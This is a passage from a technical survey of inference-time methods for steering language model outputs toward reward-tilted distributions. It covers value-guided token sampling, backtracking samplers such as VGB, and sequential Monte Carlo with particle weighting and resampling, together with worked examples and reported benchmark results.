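PARGS clearly beat ARGS on summaries, where GPT-4 preferred its output 73% of the time. On dialogue, their scores differed by 0.09, which is less than the standard error of either score. Best-of-10 was far ahead on the other two tasks, though it needs ten complete responses. PARGS added about 0.5 times the base model's computation with a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.3 times with a much smaller one, compared with 9 times for best-of-10.

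In their 2025 paper, Rashid and colleagues found a fault in PARGS too. Its score for an opening depends on which continuations happen to be in the dataset. Suppose the best response beats a rival, and the rival beats two poor responses that share the best response's opening. That opening has won only one comparison out of three, so PARGS scores it below the rival's opening. Their replacement predicts the reward of the best completion. It also scores the whole vocabulary in one call instead of one call per candidate, which cut the average generation time on the summary task from 19.4 seconds to 2.99.

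### Methods that learn the tilted value

Zhou and colleagues' method, also called Q♯, trains a network to predict the whole distribution of final rewards from a prefix. The tilted value for any β can be calculated directly from that distribution, so one network works for many tilt strengths. To collect training data, the current steered model writes the first part of a response and the base model finishes it. The network therefore trains on prefixes that steering produces, with the completions that V averages over.

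The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter scorer to steer 8-billion-parameter Llama models on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The comparison method scored prefixes by average reward.

| Test and model | Unsteered accuracy | Average-reward accuracy | Q♯ accuracy | Average-reward KL | Q♯ KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
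| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ was only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than average-reward scoring, but with half the divergence or less. The same small scorer raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 60.6% to 63.1% on MATH. The results can't be credited to the tilted value alone, because Q♯ also changed the training loss and collected data in rounds. In separate tests on MATH, replacing squared error with the distributional loss added 2 points, and a second round of data added about 1.

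*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) also retrains its scorer in rounds. It argues that a scorer trained only on the base model's responses misjudges the prefixes that steering leads to, which the base model rarely produces.

Another route gets prefix values out of a fine-tuned model. Rearranging the formula for π*(prefix) gives

β log(π*(prefix)/p(prefix)) = β log V(prefix) − β log Z

Comparing a tuned model's probabilities with the base model's therefore gives the soft value of any prefix, up to a constant. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) derives this identity to guide a tree search. Yuan and colleagues train models only on whole-response labels, then use the identity to score reasoning steps. When used to choose among complete maths solutions, their scorers beat one trained on step labels from sampled completions, with less than 1/38 of its training data.

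The identity holds for any pair of models, however badly trained. The prefix scores therefore always fit the reward implied by the tuned model, but that reward may be wrong.

Training can also avoid estimating prefix values. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two training losses that target the same whole-sequence tilt. One penalizes the error at each token separately and needs the soft value of every prefix. The other sums the errors over the response before squaring, so the intermediate values cancel and it needs only the final reward and one value for the prompt.

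## How do small errors in step scores grow with length?

When a sampler weights each token by an estimate of its tilted value, errors in the estimate can build up from token to token, so scores that are nearly right at every step can still produce a badly wrong distribution over complete responses. Rohatgi and colleagues call this error amplification. They give two small examples and a sampler that avoids the problem by sometimes deleting tokens it has already generated.

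### A 10% error on every letter

The first example uses the model from the previous section that writes a, b or c with equal probability, under a rule that forbids c. The tilted value of a prefix without a c is the probability that the base model finishes without writing one, which is (2/3)^n when n letters are left. Under the exact tilt, each letter is a or b with equal probability.

Now suppose the estimate is exact, except when the prefix ends in a, where it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. The sampler then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. For ε = 0.1, that is 52.4%.

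Over H letters, the expected surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, while the random variation in their number grows only with √H. Long responses therefore reveal the bias even though single letters don't. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. They prove that the distance here is at least of order ε√H until it gets close to 1. For ε = 0.1, the values are:

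| Letters | Correct average number of a's | Average with the error | Total variation distance | KL from the exact tilt (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 | 11 |

To keep the same total variation distance on responses 100 times as long, the scores need to be 10 times as accurate. Errors in random directions also accumulate. If each estimate is independently 10% too high or too low, the errors multiply to a different product for each response, and the spread in the logarithm of that product also grows with √H.

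All the responses in this example still obey the rule, so this doesn't matter to someone who needs only one valid string. But it distorts the relative probabilities of the valid responses, which the tilt should have preserved.

### A score that comes one step late

In the second example, the error also lowers the reward. The base model writes H random binary digits, the reward is the share of 1s, and β = 1/H, so each 1 multiplies a response's weight by e. Under the exact tilt, each digit is 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 73.1%.

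Suppose we score each prefix with the correct tilted value of the prefix without its last digit. This score is always within a factor of two of the prefix's own tilted value. But both candidates for the next digit get the same score, so the sampler reproduces the base model. The average reward is 0.5 instead of 0.73, and the divergence from the exact tilt is 0.12 nats per digit, or 12 nats for 100 digits.

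Late scores are plausible in practice, because a mistake in reasoning is often easier to see once its consequence has appeared. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task with this property. The model writes bits in groups, and the last bit of each group records whether the earlier bits contain an odd number of 1s. A response is correct only if every last bit is 0. The second-to-last bit decides the outcome, but scoring it requires computing a parity, which neural networks learn slowly. Scoring the last bit only requires checking whether it is 0. The trained scorers learned to judge the last bit of a group much earlier than the second-to-last bit.

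### When the errors do not multiply

Write V̂ for the estimated tilted value. The sampler gives a complete response the probability

q(y) = p(y) · V̂(y₁)/ẑ₁ · V̂(y₁y₂)/ẑ₂ · … · V̂(y)/ẑₘ

where ẑₜ is the average of V̂ over the possible next tokens, weighted by their base probabilities. With exact values, these constants cancel, as the previous section showed.

Wrong estimates can cancel in the same way if they are consistent, meaning that the estimate for each prefix equals the weighted average of the estimates for its one-token extensions. Then q(y) is proportional to p(y) · V̂(y), and errors at the intermediate prefixes drop out. A consistent estimate is the exact tilted value for some other reward, so the sampler draws accurately from a slightly wrong target distribution. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution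 and the intended one is at most ε/(2 + ε) for responses of any length. For ε = 0.1, that is under 5%.

The estimate in the letter example isn't consistent. The estimate for a prefix is either 1 or 1 + ε times the prefix's true value, but the estimates for its extensions average 1 + ε/2 times that value.

A network trained to predict values is not guaranteed to be consistent either. Scores calculated by comparing a tuned model with its base model are consistent by construction, and Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why they seem to work better for steering individual tokens. But steering the base model with these scores only reproduces the tuned model, which already exists. Using them to steer a different, larger model would be more useful, but they are generally not consistent there, because the larger model gives the next tokens different probabilities.

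### A sampler that can erase

The remedy is an algorithm called VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It generalizes a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling and counting problems. The partial responses form a tree that starts from the empty response and branches with each possible next token. VGB moves around this tree. From a prefix s, each move works as follows:

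1. Give the option of erasing the last token the weight V̂(s).
2. Give each possible next token v the weight p(v | s) · V̂(sv), as ordinary token-by-token sampling does.
3. Pick one of these options with probability proportional to its weight.

From the empty response, VGB can only add a token, and from a complete response it can only erase one. The version the theory covers also stays where it is half the time. It stops after a fixed number of moves and starts again if the response is incomplete.

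VGB can erase digits, so a score that comes too late to help choose a digit can still help remove a bad one. In the binary example, VGB erases the last digit 41% of the time if it was a 1 and 65% of the time if it was a 0.

We can see why the walk reaches the right distribution by giving the link between s and its extension sv the weight p(sv) · V̂(sv), where p(sv) is the base probability of the whole prefix. Multiplying the weights in steps 1 and 2 by p(s) gives the weight of the link each move would cross, so VGB always chooses among links in proportion to their weights. In the long run, such a walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links.

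A complete response has only one link. If the sampler uses the true reward for complete responses, the weight of that link is p(y) · exp(r(y)/β), the numerator of π*. Errors in the intermediate scores therefore don't change the long-run odds between complete responses. They affect only how quickly the walk settles and how much time it spends on unfinished text.

However, the walk is slow. With exact scores, it is equally likely to erase or add a token at every unfinished prefix, so it moves back and forth. It takes H² moves on average to complete a response of H tokens, or 10,000 moves for 100 tokens.

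Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB can get as close to π* as desired if every intermediate estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε and the true reward is available at the end. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of moves needed per run scales as H²(1 + ε)⁴, and the total computation scales as H³ because many runs end on an incomplete response. Making the walk spend more time at complete responses reduces the total to H². Most importantly, ε no longer has to shrink as responses get longer. Estimates that are off by a factor of two raise the bound on moves by a factor of 16, whatever the length. Without the true reward, VGB can't converge to π*, but it still avoids amplifying errors as length grows.

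Learned scores may not meet these conditions. A second theorem gives a weaker guarantee but requires the estimates to be accurate only on average over the outputs of π*. Training usually controls the average error over the base model's outputs instead. The paper proves that this isn't enough for any algorithm, because steering leads to prefixes that the base model rarely writes.

A small absolute error isn't enough either. Suppose only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ binary strings of length 100 is valid. An estimate of 0 for every prefix of up to 50 digits is never off by more than 2⁻⁵⁰, but it doesn't help find those digits.

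### What VGB achieved in experiments

Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on balanced bracket strings such as [()], with square brackets four times as common as round ones. They then gave it a prompt of 16 round brackets, which it rarely completed correctly, and trained a scorer on 10,000 of its attempts. Each method produced 3,000 completions. In the table, steps are the tokens drawn or moves made per completion.

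| Method | Correct | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best-of-8 on each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best-of-32 on blocks of eight tokens | 89.9% | 70 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Best-of-8 on each token was the most accurate method, but it kept producing the same few answers. VGB was almost as accurate, and its answers were far more varied. The momentum version of VGB reverses direction less often, which cut the number of steps by 80%.

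A second test measured how closely the positions of opening brackets matched those under the exact target, using the true reward for complete strings. Over 12 openings, the average error was 0.39 for token-by-token sampling and 0.25 for VGB. The momentum version was no better than token-by-token sampling on this test. Drawing whole responses until one was valid, which is unbiased, took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB. VGB therefore saves only about a third of the steps for completions this short, though the saving should grow with length.

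On the parity task, VGB found correct responses faster than token-by-token sampling except in the earliest stages of the scorer's training, and its advantage grew with length.

The results were more mixed with a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which wrote test cases for a Python function that adds an item to a list. VGB came closer to the correct distribution of list lengths, with an error of 70 against 92 for token-by-token sampling (standard errors 8 and 7). The two methods were about equal on the types of items and on variety. VGB was also more accurate when the scorer used the model's internal states averaged over many tokens, but not when it used only the state at the last token.

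The same model also wrote 32-token texts without the letter e, which it managed unaided in 6 of 10,000 attempts. Masking every token that contains an e can leave the model with only poor continuations, and one masked response mentions "two hamburgars". VGB needed no trained scorer for this task. It gave any prefix containing an e a score of 0 and any other prefix a score of α to the power of the number of tokens left, where α is a guess at the chance of avoiding e for one more token. Changing α scales the scores of all e-free candidates for the next token equally, so it makes no difference to token-by-token sampling, but it does control how often VGB erases. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's texts more coherent than the masked ones across a broad range of α.

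All these experiments stopped at the first complete response instead of running for a fixed number of moves. The theorems don't cover this shortcut, and according to the paper it can bias the results. It has little effect in the letter example. For ε = 0.1, the divergence from the exact tilt stays below 0.001 nats at any length, which is less than token-by-token sampling produces on a single letter.

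### Erasing a fixed number of tokens

A simpler rule is to erase a few tokens whenever a scorer detects a mistake. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, tested this on bracket strings too. They collected prefixes at which their model had gone wrong on the very next token. Continuing from these prefixes gave a valid string 33.1% of the time. Erasing some tokens first and then continuing gave:

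| Tokens erased | Valid strings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

Erasing one token barely helps, which suggests that the problem starts earlier in the text. These prefixes were unlike the training data, and erasing more tokens lets the model replace more of the unusual text.

In this test, the experimenters already knew where the errors were. Botta and colleagues then trained a one-layer scorer to find the errors, and had the model rewrite the erased tokens by always choosing the most likely token. With up to four erasures of six tokens each, accuracy on the same prefixes reached 92.1%. The gains were smaller on 10,000 new prompts that they hadn't selected for failure. Errors fell from 462 to 200 with plain sampling, and from 240 to 179 when the sampler also excluded unlikely tokens.

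The task for CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, was again to write Python test cases. The share of requested cases that were both correct and distinct rose from a baseline of 66.0% to 71.4%. A scorer that returned random numbers gave 66.3%, so the gain came from the scorer, not from erasing itself. A perfect rule-based checker gave only 71.9%. Erasing ten tokens at a time instead of four reduced the result to 62.2%, below the baseline. According to the paper, every rewrite gives an imperfect model another chance to make a mistake.

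### Later work, and where erasing is impossible

*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the idea to models that fill in tokens in any order. The sampler can hide any token again, so it can also repair a finished text. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that extending a population of partial responses in parallel can also tolerate errors in the scores, in time proportional to H instead of H². In their experiments on maths problems, however, more accurate step scores didn't go with more correct answers, and often went with fewer. Sampling closer to the target may therefore matter less on such benchmarks than the theory suggests.

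*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) studies the search for a single correct answer and shows how much backtracking helps. In its example, a solution needs n steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. A searcher who can return to the last good step needs 2n attempts on average. Without backtracking, a run succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. For 20 steps, the search takes an average of 40 attempts with backtracking and about a million complete runs without it.

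The best strategy provably never has to go back more than one step if it knows exactly how many further attempts each state needs. If an adversary can change these numbers by a small percentage, no efficient strategy works. A 1% error in an estimate of 1,000 attempts is 10 attempts, which is more than the two that one good step saves in the example. Independent random errors are less harmful because repeated measurements average them out.

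All these methods need to return to an earlier state, and so does a population method when it copies its best partial responses. A program can restore unsent text or a saved copy of a simulator, but it can't take back words that someone has read or an email or payment that an agent has sent.

A system can still compare candidates before committing to one. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for reasoning steps. The method drafts a step and accepts it with a probability based on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether it is likely to lead to a correct answer. After five rejections it picks one of the five drafts at random, favouring those with higher scores. Average accuracy across five reasoning benchmarks was higher than with beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial answers. But the method never revises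 a step it has accepted, so it can't undo a mistake that is detected one step late. It compensates by taking a majority vote over several complete solutions, which isn't possible for an agent that can act only once.

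## Can a population of partial answers recover the whole-sequence target?

A population of partial answers can recover the whole-sequence tilt if it is large enough and each answer is weighted correctly. The standard method, sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), generates N responses in parallel. The partial responses are called particles. SMC drops the particles that score badly and copies the ones that score well, instead of erasing bad tokens.

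Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe three operations, which the sampler repeats until every response is complete:

1. Extend: add a token or step to each particle, drawn from a proposal distribution. The simplest proposal is the base model.
2. Reweight: multiply each particle's weight by a factor that depends on the new text.
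3. Resample: draw N particles from the current N, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, then make all the weights equal again.

At the end, the sampler picks one complete response at random, in proportion to the final weights.

### Why the intermediate scores cancel

The factor in the reweighting step determines which distribution the population approaches. Let V̂ be the estimated tilted value of a prefix, with the true weight exp(r/β) for complete responses. We want the particles at each length to follow p(prefix) · V̂(prefix). The old particles already follow p(old) · V̂(old), and the proposal q has added one token, so the factor has to be

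w = V̂(new)/V̂(old) × p(token | old)/q(token | old)

The second ratio corrects for the proposal, and it equals 1 if the base model is the proposal. In that case, multiplying the factors over a whole response gives

V̂(y₁)/V̂(∅) · V̂(y₁y₂)/V̂(y₁) · … · exp(r(y)/β)/V̂(y₁…yₘ₋₁) = exp(r(y)/β)/V̂(∅)

Every intermediate score appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. The score of the empty response, V̂(∅), is the same for every response, so only the final reward affects the outcome.

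In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a network to produce the intermediate scores, which they call twists. Bad twists leave the final target unchanged, but they waste particles by keeping the wrong ones. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) points out that the twists have no effect if the sampler never resamples. In that case, SMC with the base model as the proposal is the same as soft best-of-n.

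The proposal correction also fixes the bias of constrained decoding. In the three-bit example, masking gave 100 a probability of 1/2, and gave 010 and 001 a probability of 1/4 each. If the masked model is the proposal, each digit contributes a factor to the string's weight equal to the share of base probability that the mask kept. That share is 1/2 when only one digit is allowed and 1 when both are. The string 100 has two forced digits and gets weight 1/4, while the other two have one forced digit each and get weight 1/2. Multiplying probability by weight gives 1/8 for all three strings, so they are equally likely, as they should be.

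*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes this correction as a form of hindsight, because it penalizes a prefix that was hard to continue within the rules. In one example, a model had to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Masking led to dead ends such as "mortg" and "infl", which break the rule only once the word continues. SMC produced complete, sensible sentences.

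### One round with four particles

Suppose the base model in the A/B example has drawn two A's and two B's as first tokens. Each A scores 5 and each B scores 1.8, so the four particles' scores total 13.6. Dividing by the total gives each A a weight of about 0.37 and each B about 0.13. Resampling then picks an A 73.5% of the time, which matches the whole-sequence tilt.

The effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, is the usual measure of how uneven the weights are. It ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to N, when all the weights are equal. Here it is 1/(2 × 0.37² + 2 × 0.13²), or about 3.3.

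Many samplers resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold such as N/2. With four particles that threshold is 2, and the effective sample size here is above it, so such a sampler would keep all four particles and carry their weights forward. Suppose one A gets a good ending and the other three particles get bad ones. The good ending multiplies a weight of 5 by 9/5, which gives 9. A bad ending multiplies a weight of 5 by 1/5, or a weight of 1.8 by 1/1.8, which gives 1 in both cases. The first-token scores cancel, and the sampler returns the good ending 9 times in 12.

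Four particles still give a biased result, because the base model doesn't always draw two A's and two B's. One time in 16 it draws four B's, and reweighting can't turn any of them into an A. Averaged over all possible draws, one resampling gives an A 68.2% of the time with four particles and 73.2% with 64.

Zhao and colleagues show that averaging the factors at each step and multiplying the averages together gives an unbiased estimate of Z at any population size. The samples can still be biased, because resampling divides each weight by a total that varies from run to run.

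### Counting the same score at every step

If a sampler multiplies by the new score without dividing by the old one, nothing cancels. Its target becomes

p(y) · V̂(y₁) · V̂(y₁y₂) · … · V̂(y)

If each score has the form exp(sₜ/β), this is a tilt by the sum of all the step scores instead of by the final reward. In the A/B example, 88.5% of responses then start with A, compared with 73.5% under the intended tilt, and 85.4% end well, compared with 79.4%. More responses end well because the tilt is stronger, moving 0.72 nats from the base model instead of 0.52. A whole-sequence tilt that moved equally far would give good endings 87.5% of the time.

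The tilt also strengthens with the number of steps. Suppose the score stays at 5 after choosing A, or at 1.8 after choosing B, for ten steps. The correct factor is 1 for each step after the first, so A keeps an advantage of about 2.8 to 1. Without the division, its advantage grows to (5/1.8)¹⁰, or about 27,000 to 1. Early choices have the most influence because every later score counts them again.

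Some well-known samplers for maths problems leave out the division. In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) resample after every step in proportion to exp(s), where s is a process reward model's score for the answer so far. They intend a product of step scores, because their model treats each step as independently accepted or rejected and they aim to sample answers in which every step is accepted.

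The algorithm doesn't quite match that model. If s is the probability of acceptance, the weight should be s, but the algorithm uses exp(s). For scores between 0 and 1, exp(s) can't favour one particle over another by more than about 2.7 to 1 in a single step, even if the other particle's step is certainly wrong. The algorithm also scores the whole partial answer each time, so one early mistake can lower many later scores.

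Over many steps, these weights can still become extreme. If one solution scores 0.9 at each of 20 steps and another scores 0.6, the first gains an advantage of about 400 to 1. Tilting once by the final score would give it an advantage of 1.35 to 1. Puri and colleagues argue that sampling is safer than search because it relies only partly on an imperfect reward model, but this argument gets weaker as solutions get longer.

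*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weights and also writes its target as a product over steps. It describes the score as an approximate probability of correctness but then treats it as a log-probability.

Multiplying step scores is harmless in some methods. Lew and colleagues define their target as a product from the start, and for a fixed rule each factor is 1 if the text still obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so counting a factor repeatedly changes nothing. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also defines its target as the base model times a product of prefix rewards. Setting every reward except the last to 1 gives the ordinary whole-sequence tilt.

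### Power-SMC

SMC can also sharpen a model without an external reward. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) targets the power distribution with exponent α. Each new token multiplies the partial answer's weight by the token's base probability raised to the power α, divided by its probability under the proposal.

The Power-SMC paper proves that, among proposals that don't look ahead, ordinary low-temperature sampling at temperature 1/α keeps this factor most stable. The factor is then the sum of each possible next token's probability raised to the power α. Low-temperature sampling divides by this same sum at each token, so Power-SMC puts back what token-level renormalization removed.

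The proof covers one token at a time, and the best proposal for one token can be poor for the whole response. In the earlier model, *a* has one certain continuation and *b* has 20 equally likely ones. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling picks *a* 1.2% of the time instead of the correct 99%. Power-SMC's second factor is 8,000 times larger after *a* than after *b*, which corrects the bias if at least one particle picks *a*. But with 64 particles, 46% of runs contain no *a*, so Power-SMC returns *a* only about 54% of the time. Drawing the first token from the base model, which picks *a* 25% of the time, would bring this close to 99%.

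Azizi and colleagues ease this problem by raising α gradually from 1, which is the base model, to 4 over the first 100 tokens. Each increase multiplies a particle's weight by its prefix probability raised to the size of the increase, and together these corrections keep the final target the same. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the gradual start raised a 7-billion-parameter maths model's accuracy from 74.0% to 76.2%.

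The standard setup uses 64 particles, checks the effective sample size every 64 tokens, and resamples if it is below 32. On average, only about 14 of the 64 particles have descendants after resampling. Turning resampling off lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 76.2% to 72.6%. The target is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the limited number of particles.

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues point out that Power-SMC's intermediate targets don't account for what can follow each prefix. Their own sampler draws several continuations to estimate this, but only when it tries to replace low-reward duplicates left by resampling. Elsewhere it uses weights that take less compute and don't look ahead. The weighting stage targets a distribution that sharpens each token, while the replacement stage targets one that sharpens whole responses, so adding particles doesn't guarantee convergence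 to either distribution.

### How many particles are enough?

If the weights are correct, the output distribution converges to the target as the number of particles grows. The number needed for a close approximation depends on the strength of the tilt, the length of the response and the accuracy of the scores.

The simplest case, soft best-of-n, resamples once from n complete responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the divergence from the tilted distribution by log(1 + c/n), where c is the variance of the weights divided by the square of their mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, c is at most sinh²(1/(2β)). With these bounds, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats takes 3 responses at β = 1 but about 52,000 at β = 0.1. Resampling during generation is an attempt to avoid needing so many responses.

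Golowich and colleagues bound the total variation distance for SMC with N particles and H tokens by

H · √(C(1 + D)/N)

Here C is the action-level coverage coefficient introduced earlier, and D measures the error in the scores. With perfect scores, C = 2 and 100 tokens, this bound requires 2 million particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1. Far fewer may be enough, but Golowich and colleagues prove that SMC can need a number of particles proportional to √H even when the scores are perfect and token-by-token sampling would need only one.

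This happens because SMC makes particles compete with each other. A variant called SMC-RS instead draws a random particle, extends it, and accepts the extension with probability proportional to V̂(new)/V̂(old). It repeats this until it has accepted N particles. With perfect scores, it is exact for any N.

If the scores are imperfect, any particle method that chooses survivors without using later scores eventually needs more particles as responses get longer. Golowich and colleagues prove that such methods need more than log H/(4 log log H) particles for long enough responses, where H is the length in tokens, even if every score is within a factor of about 20 of the truth. But this bound is below 1 for a thousand tokens, so it doesn't rule out small populations at ordinary lengths.

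Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure errors by how well each score matches the average of the scores one step later. Suppose the two always agree within a factor of 1 + ε, and a score never changes by more than a factor of L in one step. For T steps, a total variation distance of δ then needs at most

N = L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

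particles. With 20 steps, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, that is 6,400 particles for ε = 0 and about 1.7 million for ε = 0.05. They also prove that in the worst case, the computation for any sampler grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3), so avoiding exponential growth requires ε to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T.

This doesn't contradict the result of Golowich and colleagues, whose bound has no exponential term. They assume that the total error in a prefix's score stays bounded at every length, whereas mismatches of a factor of 1 + ε at every step can multiply into an error of (1 + ε)^T over T steps.

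Most evidence about small populations comes from experiments. Golowich and colleagues tested SMC on a task where they could calculate the exact prefix values. The base and target were a small Qwen model's output distributions for two different prompts. Sampling error fell as they raised the number of particles from 2 to 128, and SMC was consistently closer to the target than best-of-n or weighting without resampling. With 32 particles, better scores also gave more accurate samples.

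Accuracy on maths problems is weaker evidence about sampling, because Golowich and colleagues and Giannone and colleagues both return the highest-scoring particle instead of a random one in their main comparisons. This may find more correct answers, but the result is no longer a sample from the tilted distribution.

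## Why do particle methods commit too early, and what helps?

Particle methods commit too early because resampling permanently deletes partial answers, and it relies on scores that come before most of the answer exists. A very large population would keep some copies of every promising beginning, but most of the experiments in this section use 64 particles or fewer. Three separate problems contribute:

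- Weight degeneracy: a few particles hold nearly all the weight.
- Ancestor coalescence: all the particles descend from the same early partial answer.
- Overconfident scores: the scorer strongly prefers one partial answer on weak evidence.

Resampling fixes weight degeneracy but causes ancestor coalescence. Overconfident scores speed up the coalescence and can leave the population with the wrong ancestor.

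### What resampling fixes and what it costs

Without resampling, every step multiplies each particle's weight by a new factor, and the differences compound. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, a tiny subset of particles ends up with almost all the probability, and the computation on the rest is wasted.

In Power-SMC, which sharpens a model without an external reward, Azizi and colleagues trace these differences to the model's uncertainty. With low-temperature sampling as the proposal and exponent α, a particle's weight before any resampling satisfies

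log weight = −(α − 1) × (sum of the next-token entropies along the particle)

The entropy here is the Rényi entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. At α = 4, if the total entropies of two partial answers differ by one nat, their weights differ by a factor of e³, or about 20. When Azizi and colleagues applied the full exponent from the first token, the effective sample size of 64 particles fell to 14.5 within 64 tokens.

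Resampling replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones, so less computation goes to particles that contribute little. But copies of the same particle share its past. With multinomial resampling, the basic scheme from the previous section, two new particles have the same parent with probability Σwᵢ², which is 1 divided by the effective sample size. Even when the weights are equal, some particles are lost because others are picked more than once. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, calculate that one round with 16 equally weighted particles eliminates 36% of them on average.

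Repeated resampling further reduces the number of distinct ancestors. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (2020) notes that this number falls rapidly as runs get longer. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) proves that, under certain assumptions, the particles' family tree approaches Kingman's coalescent, a model of ancestry from population genetics. In that model, 16 equally weighted particles trace back to a single ancestor after about 30 rounds on average. With an effective sample size of 8 at each round, this takes about 15 rounds. A sampler that resamples after every reasoning step can exceed 15 rounds within one long solution.

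The effective sample size can't be used to detect this, because multinomial resampling always resets it to N. Ahmadi and colleagues counted the surviving ancestors in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that starts from blank positions and fills in several at a time. On GSM8K, an average of only 1.06 of the 16 starting particles still had descendants at the end.

Losing ancestors is sometimes acceptable. If the scores are right, the sampler should copy the better beginnings, and many systems return only one answer anyway. Losing them does lasting damage when later evidence would have reversed the ranking.

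### How a wrong score removes a branch

If we swap the scores in the earlier round with four particles, two A's and two B's, each A scores 1.8 and each B scores 5. The A's now hold 26.5% of the weight instead of 73.5%. All four draws in multinomial resampling miss the A's with probability 0.735⁴, or 0.29. If each B scores 50 times as high as each A, that probability is (50/51)⁴, or 0.92.

Once that happens, all four particles begin with B. The final reward can still change their relative weights, but it can't give weight to a branch that has no particles, and resampling "never introduces a state the set did not already contain" (*Belief Embedding Tree Search*, 2026). The sampler then returns a good ending only about 27% of the time, compared with 79.4% under the whole-sequence tilt. VGB could erase the B and choose again.

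The same wrong score does no harm if the sampler waits to resample. The two A's keep their low weights until the next score cancels the wrong one. Samplers usually resample only when the effective sample size falls below half the population. It is 3.3 with the swapped scores and 2.08 with the 50-to-1 scores, both above that threshold, so a sampler with this rule would have kept both A's.

### Process reward models overrate unfinished solutions

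Giannone and colleagues tested whether process reward models make this kind of mistake. They took 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 MATH500 problems and estimated each one's chance of success by sampling completions. The reward model consistently overestimated these chances, and a weaker reward model was further off.

The population collapses because of differences between scores that the text so far can't justify. Overrating every particle equally wouldn't cause this. If every weight were 50% too high, normalizing would remove the error. Giannone and colleagues argue that early scores should be cautious and similar, but they found that the variance of the weights rose quickly in the first steps on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Runs with a higher effective sample size also solved more problems, though hard problems might lower both the effective sample size and the success rate.

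Their remedy, entropic particle filtering, flattens the weights when the population is about to collapse. The paper's main text uses exp(s) as the weight for a score s. With scores between 0 and 1, however, the effective sample size could then never fall below 79% of N, so the remedy's trigger at 50% would never fire. The pseudocode takes the logarithm of the score first, which makes the weight s itself. At step t of at most T, it works as follows:

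1. Normalize the scores into weights and calculate the effective sample size, ESS.
2. If ESS is below N/2, set a temperature τ = max(1, (N/ESS) · (1 − t/T)).
3. Replace each weight with one proportional to sᵢ^(1/τ), and resample.

The temperature τ is highest when the weights are very uneven and the solution has just begun. The experiments used this rule only in the first half of the steps. For example, if four particles have weights 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 a tenth of the way through the solution, the effective sample size is 1.08 and τ is 3.3, so the weights become 0.55, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.14.

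An optional second rule looks one step ahead. The model writes one more step for each particle, and the reward model gives that step a score s̃ᵢ. The sampler then resamples with

aᵢ = wᵢ · s̃ᵢ / Σ wⱼ · s̃ⱼ

and discards the trial steps. This can help when a mistake shows up one step late.

Giannone and colleagues compared the annealed filter, without look-ahead, to the standard filter on 128 problems from each of four benchmarks. Both filters steered the same Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

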